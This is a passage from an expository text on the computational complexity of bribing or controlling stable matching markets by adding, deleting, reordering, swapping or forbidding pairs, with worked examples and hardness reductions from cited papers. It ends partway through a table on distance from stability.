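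The vertex women at both ends of his link must also have partners they prefer to him. Such a partner may be the point's reserve man or another edge man. Either way, the vertex man is not matched with her and must have a spare woman, because otherwise he and w\* would form a blocking pair. There are only k spare women, so this can happen at no more than k points.

The penalising women therefore have k(k−1)/2 different edge men, whose links join at most k points. K points can have that many links only if every two of them are linked, so the points form a clique. Conversely, if the network contains a clique, the outsider can add the reserve men for its points and links, as in the example.

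The budget, k + k(k−1)/2, depends only on k, not on the size of the network. Constructive-Exists-Add is therefore W[1]-hard as well as NP-hard. Finding three linked points is easy, since a network of 100 points has only 161,700 groups of three to check. But the same network has about 17 trillion groups of ten, and the corresponding budget in the market is only 55 additions.

### A small addition or none at all

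The proof that only a clique works does not depend on the budget ℓ. If the network has no clique of size k, the spare women run out however many men the outsider adds. Boehmer and colleagues therefore show that it is W[1]-hard to tell markets in which at most ℓ additions are enough from markets in which no number of additions is enough, which is a stronger result than showing that the smallest solution is hard to find. This is true even if the outsider may add agents on only one side.

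One consequence is that the problem remains NP-complete even with no limit on additions. Another is that accepting an approximate solution doesn't make it easy. Suppose a fast method could always find a set of additions at most a hundred times larger than necessary, whenever any set works. It would find a set in every market built from a network with a clique, and none in markets built from networks without one, so it would solve Clique.

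The hardness result has little bearing on a market where few agents can be added. With ten possible newcomers there are only 1,024 sets to try, and for each one the outsider can quickly check whether the target pair is in a stable matching. With 50 there are more than a quadrillion. The result therefore gives no protection when an organiser chooses among a few late applicants, but someone who recruits from a large population or invents participants faces a large search problem.

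### Why deletion is easier

An outsider who can delete any number of agents can always get m\* and w\* matched by removing everyone else. Adding agents offers no such guarantee, because the reserve may not contain agents whose addition would lead to the match.

Deletion also lets the outsider deal with the rivals one at a time. In the market built from the four-point network, deleting the three penalising women is enough to make m\*w\* possible, and it would be enough even if the network had no clique. The deletion problem therefore never depends on the difficult part of the construction.

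The first agents added may bring no visible progress. In the same market, adding a single agent never frees an edge man for a penalising woman. If the outsider adds the reserve man of an edge, the edge man takes a vertex woman instead. If the outsider adds the reserve man of a vertex, a vertex man only moves to a spare woman. Progress requires the right combination of several additions, and finding one is as hard as finding the clique.

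The difficulty therefore comes from what the reserve contains. If every rival who would be left single had a newcomer in the reserve, and the two ranked each other first, the outsider could add exactly those newcomers. Each would take one rival out of contention, as deleting that rival would. No smaller set would work, since each newcomer can partner at most one single agent. In the dance class, Anna's newcomer would be someone she likes best and who likes her best.

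### Finding a partner for one agent, or for everyone

It is simpler for an outsider to ensure only that a certain woman has some partner. Adding men never hurts her and adding women never helps her, so if there is no limit on additions, the outsider can add every man in the reserve and no women, then run deferred acceptance once. If she is still single, no other choice of additions would have found her a partner.

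The budget makes this problem difficult. Chen and Schlotter proved that it is NP-complete to decide whether at most ℓ additions can get a chosen agent matched.

Chen and Schlotter's proof modifies the translation from Clique. The chosen agent is again called w\*, but she now accepts only m\*. He prefers k(k−1)/2 "selector women" to her, who replace the penalising women, so w\* gets him only if edge men satisfy all the selectors. As before, each point has a vertex woman who can hold up an edge man, and a reserve man who can take her out of the way. But the proof drops the vertex men and the spare women, so only the budget limits how many points the outsider can add reserve men at.

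Chen and Schlotter show that leaving an edge man with a vertex woman, to avoid adding her reserve man, does not reduce the number of additions needed. The outsider could add her reserve man and leave out the reserve man for that edge, so that the edge man goes back to his edge woman. The number of additions stays the same, and w\* still has her partner. Repeating this exchange leads to a solution in which all the vertex women in question have their reserve men. A limit of k + k(k−1)/2 additions then covers enough edges only if those edges form a clique.

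If we remove the link AC, the four-point network no longer has three points that are all linked to each other. In the market of Boehmer and colleagues, no additions can then match m\* with w\*. In Chen and Schlotter's market, six additions are too few to get w\* matched, but seven are enough, because the outsider can then add the agents for all three remaining links and all four points.

The same construction shows that it is NP-complete to decide whether adding agents can produce a stable matching in which everyone present has a partner. Here, Chen and Schlotter include "dummy men" for the vertex women whose points are not in the clique. The original four-point network needs one dummy man, who is matched with D's vertex woman. The market then starts with twelve women and six men, and adding the six reserve men for the clique lets everyone be matched.

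A larger budget makes no difference for this goal in their market. The reserve contains only men, so exactly six must be added for everyone to be matched. Without the link AC, adding the seven men needed to give w\* a partner leaves the dummy man single, and no other set of additions matches everyone.

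## Changing lists or forbidding pairs so that a chosen pair can be matched

Three of the five actions leave everyone in the market. Reorder and Swap change their rankings, and the third forbids a pair. An outsider may need a different number of actions to reach the same target, depending on which of the three they use.

In the example market, the outsider needed one deletion to match m3 with w1. Suppose everyone stays and the matching is {m1w2, m2w3, m3w1}. Both m2 and m3 have their first choices, so any blocking pair must include m1. He can't block with w3, who prefers m2, but he and w1 do block because they rank each other first. Forbidding that pair makes the matching stable. One Reorder is also enough, because m1 no longer wants w1 if he puts w2 at the top of his list.

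Swap needs two exchanges. m1 ranks w2 two places below w1, and w1 ranks m3 two places below m1, so stopping m1 and w1 from blocking takes two exchanges in either list. The other matching with the target pair, {m1w3, m2w2, m3w1}, has three blocking pairs: m1w1, m2w1 and m2w3. One exchange only changes how one agent compares two partners, so it removes at most one blocking pair and cannot make this matching stable.

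Whether m3 and w1 are certain to be matched depends on which list the outsider changes. If the outsider moves m3 to the top of w1's list, m3 and w1 rank each other first, so they are together in every stable matching. If the outsider instead moves w2 to the top of m1's list, the women's best matching {m1w1, m2w2, m3w3} is still stable, so m3 may end up with w3.

With Reorder, the outsider may not change the lists of the target pair, so w1's list stays fixed. This rule keeps the problem from becoming trivial, but a real briber might well be able to influence one of the two. Swap needs no such rule because moving someone to the top of a list can take up to n−1 swaps. Moving m\* and w\* to the top of each other's lists always works, so 2(n−1) swaps are always enough.

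### Why buying off the rivals is too expensive

For all three actions, it is W[1]-hard to decide whether ℓ changes are enough to match a chosen pair. Boehmer and colleagues prove this by adapting their reduction from Clique, in which m\* prefers k(k−1)/2 penalising women to w\* and each of these women needs an edge man to keep her away from m\*.

In the market built for Add, the outsider could succeed here whether or not the network has a clique. The outsider could forbid m\* from pairing with any penalising woman, or move him to the bottom of each of these women's lists. Either takes k(k−1)/2 actions, which is within the budget of k + k(k−1)/2.

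To rule out this shortcut, Boehmer and colleagues add an equal number of *penalising men*, whom w\* prefers to m\*. Dealing with each penalising agent individually now takes k(k−1) actions, which exceeds the budget if k is greater than 3. The outsider can use fewer actions with new edge gadgets, in which a single action frees one partner for a penalising woman and one for a penalising man. Each gadget has an edge man, an edge woman and four helpers.

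| Agent | Preferences, best first |
|---|---|
| Edge man | helper woman A, the vertex women at the ends of his link, the penalising women |
| Edge woman | helper man A, the vertex men at the ends of her link, the penalising men |
| Helper man A | helper woman B, the edge woman |
| Helper woman A | helper man B, the edge man |
| Helper man B | helper woman B, helper woman A |
| Helper woman B | helper man B, helper man A |

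At the start, the two B helpers are matched with each other. The edge man is matched with his first choice, helper woman A, and the edge woman is matched with hers, helper man A. If the outsider forbids the pair of B helpers, helper man B turns to helper woman A, who leaves the edge man for him. Helper woman B turns to helper man A, who leaves the edge woman for her. With Reorder, the outsider gets the same result by putting helper woman A at the top of helper man B's list.

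The freed edge man and edge woman then turn to the vertex agents at the two ends of their link. Each vertex man starts out matched with his vertex woman, although both would prefer an edge agent. One action in their gadget gives both their first choice, so they no longer compete for the edge agents.

With k = 6, there are 15 penalising women, 15 penalising men and a budget of 21 actions. If the network has a clique of six points, the outsider can act in 15 edge gadgets and six vertex gadgets. If the outsider instead uses two actions directly on one penalising woman and one penalising man, the remaining 14 of each still require actions in 14 edge gadgets. That makes 16 actions and leaves five for the points. Five points have at most ten links between them, so some of the freed edge agents would be drawn to vertex agents who still want them.

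In general, bribing a penalising agent directly takes one action, while dealing with it through an edge gadget takes half an action. Each direct bribe therefore leaves half an action less for the vertex gadgets. Boehmer and colleagues show that, when k is at least 6, direct bribes never help the outsider stay within budget, so success still requires a clique. Reorder is hard even if the outsider may rewrite only one side's lists.

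If the budget is fixed at one or two Reorders, an exhaustive search is still possible. A list of 100 names can be ordered in more than 10^157 ways, but the outsider needs to try only 100 of them for each rewritten list, one for each name that could come first. This is enough because a successful plan still works if each agent whose list is rewritten puts its partner in the target matching first.

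### Dummy agents that make swaps expensive

For Swap, Boehmer and colleagues prove a stronger result by imitating Add, so that one swap has the same effect as one addition. Each reserve man gets a "guard", a woman who ranks him first and whom he ranks first. While the two are matched, the other agents are matched as if he were absent. The guard's second choice is a stand-in man who ranks her first. If the outsider swaps the top two names in her list, she takes the stand-in and the reserve man is free to approach other women.

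To prevent the outsider from solving the problem with other swaps, Boehmer and colleagues put long rows of dummy agents between all the other neighbouring names in the lists, so that exchanging those names would take too many swaps.

The dummies must also stay matched with one another, or the outsider could use them to change the market, so they have circular preferences. The dummy men and dummy women are each numbered from 1 to r. Each dummy woman ranks the dummy man with her own number first, then continues upward, returning to 1 after r. The dummy men rank the dummy women in the same way, and all the dummies rank everybody else last.

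With three dummies on each side, suppose the outsider wants dummy women 1 and 2 to trade partners. Woman 1's list is 1, 2, 3, so putting man 2 above man 1 takes one swap. Woman 2's list is 2, 3, 1, so putting man 1 above man 2 takes two, for a total of three. If instead all three women trade, each taking the next woman's partner, each list needs one swap, and the total is again three. With r dummies on each side, breaking up any of the dummy pairs takes at least r swaps. When dummies trade partners among themselves, the distances from old partners to new ones add up to at least one full turn of the circle, which is r places. For a dummy to prefer a real agent to the original partner, the real agent has to move past all r dummies on the dummy's list.

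If the network has no clique, the Add market has no solution, however many additions are allowed. With Swap, a solution always exists, but the dummies can make it require a very large number of swaps. Suppose the market has s agents on each side without the dummies, and each row contains s^c dummies, where c is a constant that the designer of the market chooses. With the dummies, the market has roughly s^(c+1) agents on each side. If the network has a clique, s³ swaps are enough, and otherwise at least s^c are necessary.

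With c = 39, the two numbers differ by a factor of s^36, while n, the number of agents on each side, is about s^40, so the factor is about n^0.9. A fast method that always came within a smaller factor of the minimum could tell the two kinds of market apart. A larger c brings the exponent closer to 1. So for every ε above zero, no efficient method can guarantee a solution within a factor of order n^(1−ε) of the minimum, unless W[1]-hard problems are fixed-parameter tractable. Here "efficient" includes methods whose running time grows arbitrarily fast with the budget. The result holds even if the outsider may only swap the top two names in the women's lists.

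This result can hardly be improved. Whenever at least one swap is necessary, raising m\* and w\* to the top of each other's lists takes at most 2(n−1) times the minimum number of swaps. This obvious solution therefore has nearly the best guarantee that any efficient method can offer. In a particular market, a search may find a solution that needs far fewer swaps.

### Rewriting at most twice as many lists as necessary

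An outsider who uses Reorder can do much better. Boehmer and colleagues start from the deletion algorithm, which finds the rivals of m\* and w\* who cannot get a partner they prefer to the target. The outsider keeps these single rivals in the market and finds them partners.

Since the two sides are equal in number, the algorithm leaves equally many men and women single. The outsider changes each single rival's list to put all the single agents on the other side first, then finds a stable matching among the single agents, which gives everyone a partner. The rivals whose lists changed prefer their new partners to anyone who already had a partner, and the agents who already had partners prefer those partners to anyone who was single. The target pair therefore stays matched.

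In the search for a way to match m3 with w1, m1 was the only unmatched rival and w2 the only unmatched woman. The method moves w2 to the top of m1's list, which is the one Reorder from the beginning of this section.

The method can also use twice as many actions as necessary. If the target is m1w2, the rivals w1 and m2 are both single, so the outsider rewrites both their lists to pair them. But moving m2 to the top of w1's list is enough, because m2 already prefers w1 to w2. This takes one Reorder, which here is also a single swap, and makes the matching {m1w2, m2w1, m3w3} stable.

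The method never does worse than this, because changing one agent's list can give partners to at most two agents who were single. The proof, like the one for deletion, uses paths that alternate between old and new pairs. There is at most one such path, and it includes the agent whose list changed. A deleted agent is always at one end of the path, so only the agent at the other end can gain a partner. An agent whose list changed can be in the middle, and then the agents at both ends may gain partners. If they do, the path starts and ends with a new pair, so it contains an odd number of pairs and has a man at one end and a woman at the other.

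Suppose the algorithm finds ten single rivals. Any successful plan must match all of them, and each rewritten list helps at most two, including the agent whose list it is. Any such plan therefore rewrites at least five lists, while the method rewrites ten. The method takes O(n²) steps, as the deletion algorithm does.

This argument depends on there being equal numbers of men and women. Boehmer and colleagues give a counterexample with one more man than women. With ten women and eleven men, the woman w\* prefers nine men to the target man m\* and ranks only one man, m′, below him. The other nine women all rank m′ first. m\* ranks w\* first, and all the other men rank her last.

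Without the target pair, nine women and ten men remain. One of the women takes m′, so one of the nine rivals is left single. Every rival would rather have w\* than stay single, so all nine must be matched with the other women, leaving m′ single. Each of these women ranks m′ first, and he prefers having a partner to being single, so the outsider needs nine Reorders, one for each woman's list, even though only one rival was left single. In larger markets of the same kind, the gap between the number of single rivals and the number of Reorders needed grows with the number of women.

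### Getting one agent matched by forbidding pairs

An outsider may only want a certain agent to have a partner, no matter who. Mnich and Schlotter (2016) studied this goal in *Stable Marriage with Covering Constraints*, before Boehmer and colleagues began their work on bribery and control. In the paper, a central agency favours certain participants, either because it takes bribes or because it wants to help disadvantaged people. If no stable matching gives all of them a partner, the agency looks for a matching that does, with as few blocking pairs as possible.

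Chen and Schlotter point out that this amounts to forbidding pairs. The agency can make a matching with k blocking pairs stable by forbidding those pairs. Conversely, if a matching is stable after the agency has forbidden k pairs, only those pairs could have blocked it before. An organiser who cannot change the rules can therefore treat the number of forbidden pairs as the number of couples who would have a reason to complain.

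In the example market with a fourth man, m4, whom all the women rank last, forbidding two pairs is enough to get him matched. If m2 and m3 may not pair with w2, the matching {m1w1, m3w3, m4w2} is stable and m2 is single. Forbidding one pair isn't enough, though one deletion was. If m4 is matched, the man left single forms a blocking pair with m4's partner, so that pair must be forbidden, but every such matching has at least one other blocking pair.

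Mnich and Schlotter proved that the problem is W[1]-hard even if there is only one favoured woman, she accepts only one man, and no woman accepts more than three. It may therefore be hard to get somebody matched even when only one partner is possible. The difficulty is finding new partners for the women the man prefers to the favoured woman, since each of them might otherwise block the match.

However, the agency may not need to forbid many pairs. Suppose every man accepts at most five women. The agency can match the favoured woman with her first choice by forbidding him from pairing with the other women on his list, of whom there are at most four. To check whether fewer forbidden pairs are enough, it can run deferred acceptance for every set of up to three pairs. This takes polynomial time as long as the limit on list length stays fixed. The hardness result therefore offers little protection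 in markets where applicants list only a few places.

### When a participant gets someone else to lie

In all of these cases, the person who plans the changes may be outside the market. A participant can also arrange for someone else to misreport. *Accomplice Manipulation of the Deferred Acceptance Algorithm* (Hosseini, Umar and Vaish, 2020) studies the case where the men propose and a woman asks a man, the accomplice, to submit a false list so that she gets a better partner.

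Their example has four men and four women.

| Agent | Preferences, best first |
|---|---|
| m1 | w3, w2, w1, w4 |
| m2 | w1, w4, w2, w3 |
| m3 | w2, w4, w1, w3 |
| m4 | w2, w1, w3, w4 |
| w1 | m4, m3, m1, m2 |
| w2 | m4, m3, m2, m1 |
| w3 | m3, m1, m2, m4 |
| w4 | m2, m1, m3, m4 |

If everyone is honest, w1 receives only one proposal, from m2, and ends up with him although she ranks him last. Lying about her own preferences can't help her, since she has no other proposal to choose from. So she asks m1 to put her at the top of his list. He proposes to her, and she drops m2, who moves on to w4. After w2 and then w4 reject m3, he proposes to w1, who leaves m1 for him because he is her second choice and she prefers him to m1. Finally, m1 proposes to w3 and ends up with her, as he would have if he had been honest.

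Hosseini and colleagues call this a *no-regret* manipulation because the accomplice's match does not get worse. They prove that moving one woman up his list is always enough. Trying each woman in turn and running deferred acceptance each time therefore finds the best lie for a given accomplice in O(n³) steps. Bribery with Reorder is harder because the outsider has to choose a combination of agents whose changes work together, whereas here there is one known accomplice.

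After a no-regret manipulation of this simple form, the resulting matching is also stable for the true lists, so the woman can get no better partner than her partner in the women's best stable matching. A briber who wants to match m\* and w\* needs to act only if no stable matching pairs them, and in those cases a no-regret accomplice cannot help w\* get m\*.

If the accomplice is willing to accept a worse partner, perhaps for a payment, the woman may do better. In the original three-by-three market, m1 can help w2 by putting her first on his list. When the men propose, w2 then gets m1 instead of m3, her last choice, while m1 falls from his first choice to his last. An outsider who wanted to match m3 with w1 would buy the same change. Under the true lists, m1 and w1 form a blocking pair. Hosseini and colleagues show that every blocking pair after such a manipulation includes the accomplice,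 so the others have no reason to leave their partners for one another.

In random markets with eight agents on each side, 9.99% of women could gain through a no-regret accomplice, compared with 4.18% who could gain by reordering their own lists. The first figure applies when each woman can choose any man as her accomplice, so it is too high for a woman who knows only a few of the men. In markets of 40 men and 40 women, however, a choice of four men was enough for women to do better on average with a no-regret accomplice than by reordering their own lists.

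The woman and her accomplice can also both lie. *Two for One & One for All* (Hosseini, Umar and Vaish, 2022) gives an example in which neither can improve her match by lying alone, but together they get her first choice. The best joint lie is still easy to find by trying about n³ combinations of the two men she puts at the top of her list and the woman he promotes. Unlike the best lie by a no-regret accomplice alone, the best joint lie may produce a matching that is unstable for the true lists.

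Other pairs may respond by manipulating lists too. Hosseini, Lisowski and Pathak (2025), in *Two-Sided Manipulation Games in Stable Matching Markets*, show that if the men respond with arbitrary false lists, the pairs may keep changing them forever. But if each man only moves women up his list and keeps his partner, every change leaves all the women at least as well off, and the matching remains stable for the true lists. The women can't keep improving forever, so the process ends after a polynomial number of steps, when no pair can gain by changing the man's list again.

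A group of accomplices helping the same woman would be closer to a briber who can bribe several agents. In *Strategic Aspects of Stable Matching Markets*, Hosseini and Pathak list as open problems whether such a group can help a woman whom no member could help alone, and whether its best plan is easy to compute. The simple rule for one accomplice may fail for a group, because some men might have to move women down their lists while others move women up.

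## Making a chosen matching stable

An outsider who wants to match one pair must also decide whom everyone else should be matched with, and for most actions that choice makes the problem hard. In Exact-Exists, the outsider has already chosen a complete matching M\* and wants to make it stable. This goal is more demanding, but usually easier to plan for. The outsider can check every man and woman to find the pairs that block M\*, and then only has to eliminate them. Boehmer and colleagues show that the problem can be solved in polynomial time for Swap, Reorder, Add and forbidding pairs, the four actions for which matching a single pair is NP-hard.

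Forbidding pairs is the simplest case. The outsider has to forbid every blocking pair and no others, so the number of actions equals the number of blocking pairs. Finding them takes O(n²) steps. In the example market, the matching {m1w3, m2w2, m3w1} has the blocking pairs m1w1, m2w1 and m2w3, so making it stable takes three actions.

Chen and Schlotter note that the same count works in Stable Roommates. They also connect it with research on "almost stable" matchings, which have as few blocking pairs as possible. In that research the matching is not given in advance, and finding it can be hard. For instance, Biró and colleagues proved in 2010 that when agents may find others unacceptable, it is NP-hard to find a matching with the fewest blocking pairs among those that give everyone a partner.

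### Rewriting as few lists as possible

A single Reorder can remove several blocking pairs. If the outsider moves w2 to the top of m2's list, m2 no longer wants to leave her for anyone, so neither m2w1 nor m2w3 still blocks {m1w3, m2w2, m3w1}. The outsider therefore needs the smallest group of agents that includes at least one member of every blocking pair.

We can draw the agents as points and link two of them if they form a blocking pair. A set of points that touches every link is called a *vertex cover*. Finding a smallest one is NP-hard in general, but fast methods exist for two-sided networks like this one, where every link joins a man and a woman. Dénes Kőnig proved that the smallest vertex cover in a two-sided network has as many points as the largest set of links that share no endpoints. It can't have fewer, because no point touches more than one of those links.

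In the example, the blocking pairs m1w1 and m2w3 have no agent in common, so the outsider needs at least two Reorders. Two are enough, because each of the three blocking pairs includes m2 or w1. In a market with n agents on each side, finding the smallest vertex cover takes O(n^2.5) steps.

### Counting swaps

With Swap, the outsider can stop m and w from blocking the matching by moving m's intended partner above w on m's list, or w's intended partner above m on w's list. Either takes one swap for each place the partner moves up, so the outsider also has to consider how far apart two people are on a list.

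For a given number of swaps in one list, no change is better than moving the intended partner up. With i swaps, the outsider can push a rival below the partner only if the rival starts at most i places above, and moving the partner up i places passes all such rivals.

Boehmer and colleagues illustrate the problem with another small market, in which the outsider again wants {m1w3, m2w2, m3w1}.

| Agent | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
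|---|---|---|---|
| m1 | w1 | w2 | w3 |
| m2 and m3 | w2 | w3 | w1 |
| w1 and w3 | m1 | m2 | m3 |
| w2 | m1 | m3 | m2 |

There are three blocking pairs, and the outsider can deal with each of them in either of two lists.

| Blocking pair | Swaps in the man's list | Swaps in the woman's list |
|---|---|---|
| m1w1 | 2 | 2 |
| m1w2 | 1 | 2 |
| m3w2 | 2 | 1 |

Adding up the fewest swaps needed for each pair gives four, but three are enough. The two swaps that move w3 above w1 in m1's list also move her above w2, so m1w2 stops blocking without further swaps. One swap in w2's list, which puts m2 above m3, deals with the last pair. An outsider who treated each pair separately could easily miss this, because m1w1 can be stopped from blocking with the same number of swaps in w1's list as in m1's. Changing w1's list does nothing about m1w2, however, and the plan then takes four swaps.

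Boehmer and colleagues find the best combination in any market by translating the task into *Minimum Cut*. In that problem, the goal is to remove one-way arcs from a weighted network so that no route leads from a point called the source to a point called the sink, while keeping the total weight of the removed arcs as small as possible. Every blocking pair gets two points, one for the man's list and one for the woman's. In the example, "m1:w1" stands for dealing with the pair m1w1 in m1's list, and "w1:m1" for dealing with it in w1's list.

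1. Each man's points form a chain that starts at the source, with the pair that takes the most swaps first. The arc leading to each point has as its weight the number of swaps needed in his list for that pair.
2. Each woman's points form a chain that ends at the sink, with the pair that takes the most swaps last. The arc leaving each point has as its weight the number of swaps needed in her list for that pair.
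3. For every blocking pair, an arc leads from the man's point to the woman's point. Its weight is infinite, so the outsider can't afford to cut it.

The example has six arcs that the outsider can cut.

| Arc | Weight |
|---|---|
| source → m1:w1 | 2 |
| m1:w1 → m1:w2 | 1 |
| source → m3:w2 | 2 |
| w1:m1 → sink | 2 |
| w2:m3 → w2:m1 | 1 |
| w2:m1 → sink | 2 |

Each blocking pair has one route from the source to the sink. The route for m1w1 runs through m1:w1 and w1:m1. The route for m1w2 also starts with m1:w1, then passes through m1:w2 and w2:m1. The route for m3w2 runs through m3:w2, w2:m3 and w2:m1.

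Cutting the arc from the source to m1:w1 costs 2 and breaks the first two routes, just as moving w3 to the top of m1's list removes both of his blocking pairs. Cutting the arc from w2:m3 to w2:m1 costs 1 and breaks the third. No cut costs less than 3 in total, because the routes for m1w1 and m3w2 share no arc, and breaking them costs at least 2 and 1 respectively.

A minimum-weight cut never includes two arcs from the same agent's chain, because cutting one already breaks every route through the other. If the cut includes an arc from an agent's chain, the arc's weight is the number of places to move the intended partner up that agent's list. The method takes O(n⁴) steps and finds the exact minimum, but for a single target pair, even a good approximation probably can't be computed efficiently.

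### Several partners and strong preferences

In many labour markets, a firm can hire several people. *Preference Swaps for the Stable Matching Problem* (Eiben, Gutin and colleagues, 2021) extended the result to markets where agents on both sides may have several partners. Replacing a firm that has two vacancies with two copies that have one each doesn't work, because counting swaps in the copies' separate lists doesn't give the number of swaps in the firm's single list.

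The chains from the minimum cut don't work either. Suppose a firm ranks four applicants x, y, a, b and should hire a and b, but x and y would both rather work there than in their intended jobs. Moving x below a and b takes three swaps, because x also has to pass y, and y still blocks the matching afterwards. Moving only y takes two swaps, and moving both takes four. So stopping the highest-ranked rival from blocking no longer stops the others as well.

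It does reduce the number of swaps they need, though. Moving y takes two swaps if the outsider leaves x alone, but only one more if x has to move anyway. The number of swaps is *submodular* if already dealing with some items never increases the number of extra swaps another item needs. General methods can minimise submodular quantities in polynomial time. Eiben and colleagues prove that the total number of swaps is submodular in how the blocking pairs are divided between the workers' lists and the firms' lists, and use such a method to find the division that needs the fewest swaps.

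Counting swaps ignores how strongly an agent prefers one partner to another. Bérczi, Csáji and Király (2024), in *Manipulating the outcome of stable marriage and roommates problems*, study the case where agents rate each other with numbers. The approach comes from inverse optimisation, as their preprint, *Manipulating the outcome of stable matching and roommates problems*, explains. Ordinary optimisation finds the best solution for known weights, whereas inverse optimisation changes the weights as little as possible to make a given solution the best. Here the weights are the agents' ratings, and the aim is to make M\* stable with the smallest total change in those ratings. It is enough for an intended partner's rating to equal a rival's, because a pair blocks only if both members strictly prefer each other to their assigned partners.

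Suppose all the agents in the market with three blocking pairs rate their first choice 3, their second 2 and their third 1. The smallest sufficient change in ratings is then three points in total, the same as the number of swaps. Now suppose m1 rates w1 at 10 instead. His ranking is unchanged, so three swaps are still enough, but making him rate w3 as highly as w1 takes nine points. The outsider can use only four points by raising w1's rating of m3 by two, m1's rating of w3 by one, and w2's rating of m2 by one.

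Bérczi, Csáji and Király give a polynomial-time method for two-sided markets, even when agents can have several partners. For each agent and each set of rivals, a linear program finds the cheapest change that deals with those rivals. These costs are again submodular, and a vertex cover method for such costs finds the best plan. The method still works when changing a rating costs more per point for some agents than for others, or when the outsider can change each rating only within limits. The one-sided version is NP-hard.

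If the outsider may not change how agents rate their intended partners, the problem becomes very simple. The outsider can only lower the ratings of rivals, and lowering one rival's rating does nothing about another rival. The outsider can therefore treat every blocking pair separately and lower the rating on whichever side is cheaper.

Individual prices don't make the problem hard either, although the algorithm that chooses deletions for a single pair doesn't work with them. Boehmer and colleagues note that all their results for a complete target matching carry over to individual prices. With Reorder, for example, the outsider looks for the vertex cover with the lowest total price, which is also easy to find in a two-sided network.

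### Additions the outsider can't avoid

With Add and Delete, only the part of M\* among the agents present has to be stable, so some agents may stay single.

With Add, the outsider has almost no choice about which agents to add. Boehmer and colleagues call an agent lonely if it is present but its intended partner isn't. Everyone prefers having a partner to being single, so a lonely man and a lonely woman would form a blocking pair. Therefore, only one side can have lonely agents after the additions.

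Suppose this is the women's side. Every man in the market then needs his intended partner, so the outsider must add her if she is in the reserve. If a man prefers some lonely woman to his partner, the two block the matching until her own intended partner arrives, so the outsider must add him as well. He may prefer another lonely woman, whose intended partner the outsider must then add too.

When no such woman is left, every addition so far was unavoidable. If a blocking pair remains, both of its members already have their intended partners, so adding more people can't help. The outsider checks whether the matching is stable and within the budget, repeats the procedure with the sides swapped, and chooses the smaller solution. This takes O(n²) steps.

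For example, suppose w1's list in the original example market reads m2, m1, m3 instead of m1, m2, m3, and the outsider wants {m1w2, m2w1, m3w3}. At first only m2 and the three women are present. Since m2 prefers w3, who is lonely, to w1, the outsider has to add m3. But m3 prefers w2, who is also lonely, to w3, so the outsider has to add m1 too. Now everyone is present and the matching is stable.

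With w1's original list, no choice of additions would work, because the outsider would have to make the same two additions, and m1 and w1 would then form a blocking pair.

### Why deletion is the exception

Delete is the only hard action when the target is a complete matching, although it is the only easy one when the target is one pair. Boehmer and colleagues attribute this to the difference in goals. An outsider who only cares about one pair can let agents who lose their partners match with anybody. With a complete matching, each agent must have its intended partner or stay single, and a single agent is willing to form a blocking pair with anyone.

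In the original example market, the only blocking pair for {m3w1, m2w3, m1w2} is m1w1, and deleting m1 is enough to make the matching stable. Deleting w1 also removes this pair, but it leaves m3 single. Since w3 prefers m3 to m2, m3w3 becomes a blocking pair, and the outsider needs a second deletion. Deleting m3 leaves the stable matching {m1w2, m2w3}, but deleting w3 leaves m2 single, and he then forms a blocking pair with w2.

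Boehmer and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-complete by translating Independent Set into it, the problem of deciding whether a network has k points with no links between them. Every point becomes a vertex man and a vertex woman, whom M\* pairs with each other. In a network of p points, each point also gets 2p dummy men and 2p dummy women, whom M\* pairs by number.

| Agent | Preferences, best first |
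|---|---|
| Vertex man | the vertex women of linked points, his own vertex woman, the dummy women of his point |
| Vertex woman | the vertex men of linked points, her own vertex man, the dummy men of her point |
| Dummy man | the vertex woman of his point, the dummy woman with his number |
| Dummy woman | the vertex man of her point, the dummy man with her number |

Every agent ranks the remaining agents below these. The budget of 2(p − k) is enough to delete the vertex pairs of all but k points.

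If the outsider deletes a vertex man but not his vertex woman, she is left single and forms a blocking pair with any dummy man of her point, since all of them rank her first. The budget is too small to delete all these dummy men, so the outsider must delete her too. The same argument holds with the sexes exchanged, so the outsider can only delete vertex agents in pairs.

If two points are linked and both their vertex pairs stay, the vertex man of one and the vertex woman of the other prefer each other to their partners. For the matching to be stable, then, no two points whose pairs stay can be linked, and the budget is too small to delete all but fewer than k pairs. Conversely, if the network has k points with no links between them, the outsider can delete the vertex pairs of all the others. The vertex agents who stay then have their first choices among the people present, and the matching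 is stable. It is also the only stable matching, so the same proof covers Exact-Unique.

Suppose a network has points A, B, C and D and links AB, AC, BC and CD. The market has 36 men and 36 women. With a budget of four, the outsider can delete the vertex pairs of B and C, because the remaining points, A and D, are not linked. A budget of two is not enough, because it leaves three points, and any three include a link.

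For Reorder, the outsider also had to choose at least one end of every link, but the links ran only between men and women. With Delete, each point of the network stands for a couple, so three couples can all conflict with one another, as those of A, B and C do. The fast methods for two-sided networks therefore don't apply.

An outsider who can delete only a few agents can still find a solution quickly. At least one member of every blocking pair must be deleted, because deleting other agents never gives either member a better partner. The outsider picks any blocking pair and tries deleting each member separately. After each deletion, they list the blocking pairs again, including any new ones, and repeat until none remain or they have used all ℓ deletions. There are at most 2^ℓ sequences of choices, so the search takes O(2^ℓ n²) steps and the problem is fixed-parameter tractable. For ten deletions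 in a market with a thousand agents on each side, that is roughly a billion steps, whereas trying every set of ten agents would mean checking more than 10^26 sets.

### Naming only part of the matching

An outsider may care about more than one pair but not all of them. If the outsider names j of the n pairs, there are (n − j)! ways to match the remaining agents. For Swap, Reorder and forbidding pairs, Boehmer and colleagues suggest completing the matching in each of these ways and running the fast method on each result. Three unnamed pairs give six possible matchings, while ten give more than three million. The problem becomes harder as the outsider names fewer pairs, and with a single named pair it is Constructive-Exists.

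The outsider may also want a certain kind of matching without naming any pairs. Eiben and colleagues consider a policy maker who wants as few unemployed workers and unfilled vacancies as possible. If some workers and firms find each other unacceptable, the stable matchings may leave more of them unmatched than necessary. Given a maximum matching, meaning one with as many pairs as possible, the policy maker can quickly work out how many swaps it would take to make it stable. But deciding whether k swaps are enough to make at least one maximum matching stable is W[1]-hard, even if some matching gives everyone a partner.

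Chen, Skowron and Sorge (2019), in *Matchings under Preferences*, study a similar trade-off. They call a matching nearly stable if a limited number of swaps would make it stable, and look for one that also gives everyone a partner or gives agents good partners overall. Finding one is NP-hard, but if the limit applies to the total number of swaps, they give a polynomial-time method for each fixed limit.

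### Distance from stability

The minimum number of changes is also a matching's *distance from stability*, which an organiser like Professor X could use to choose between unstable matchings. Boehmer and colleagues consider Swap the most suitable measure because it is the most fine-grained.

The original example market has six complete matchings. Their distances depend on which action we count.

| Matching | Pairs to forbid | Lists to rewrite | Swaps |
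|---|---|---|---|
| {m1w1, m2w3, m3w2} | 0 | 0 | 0 |
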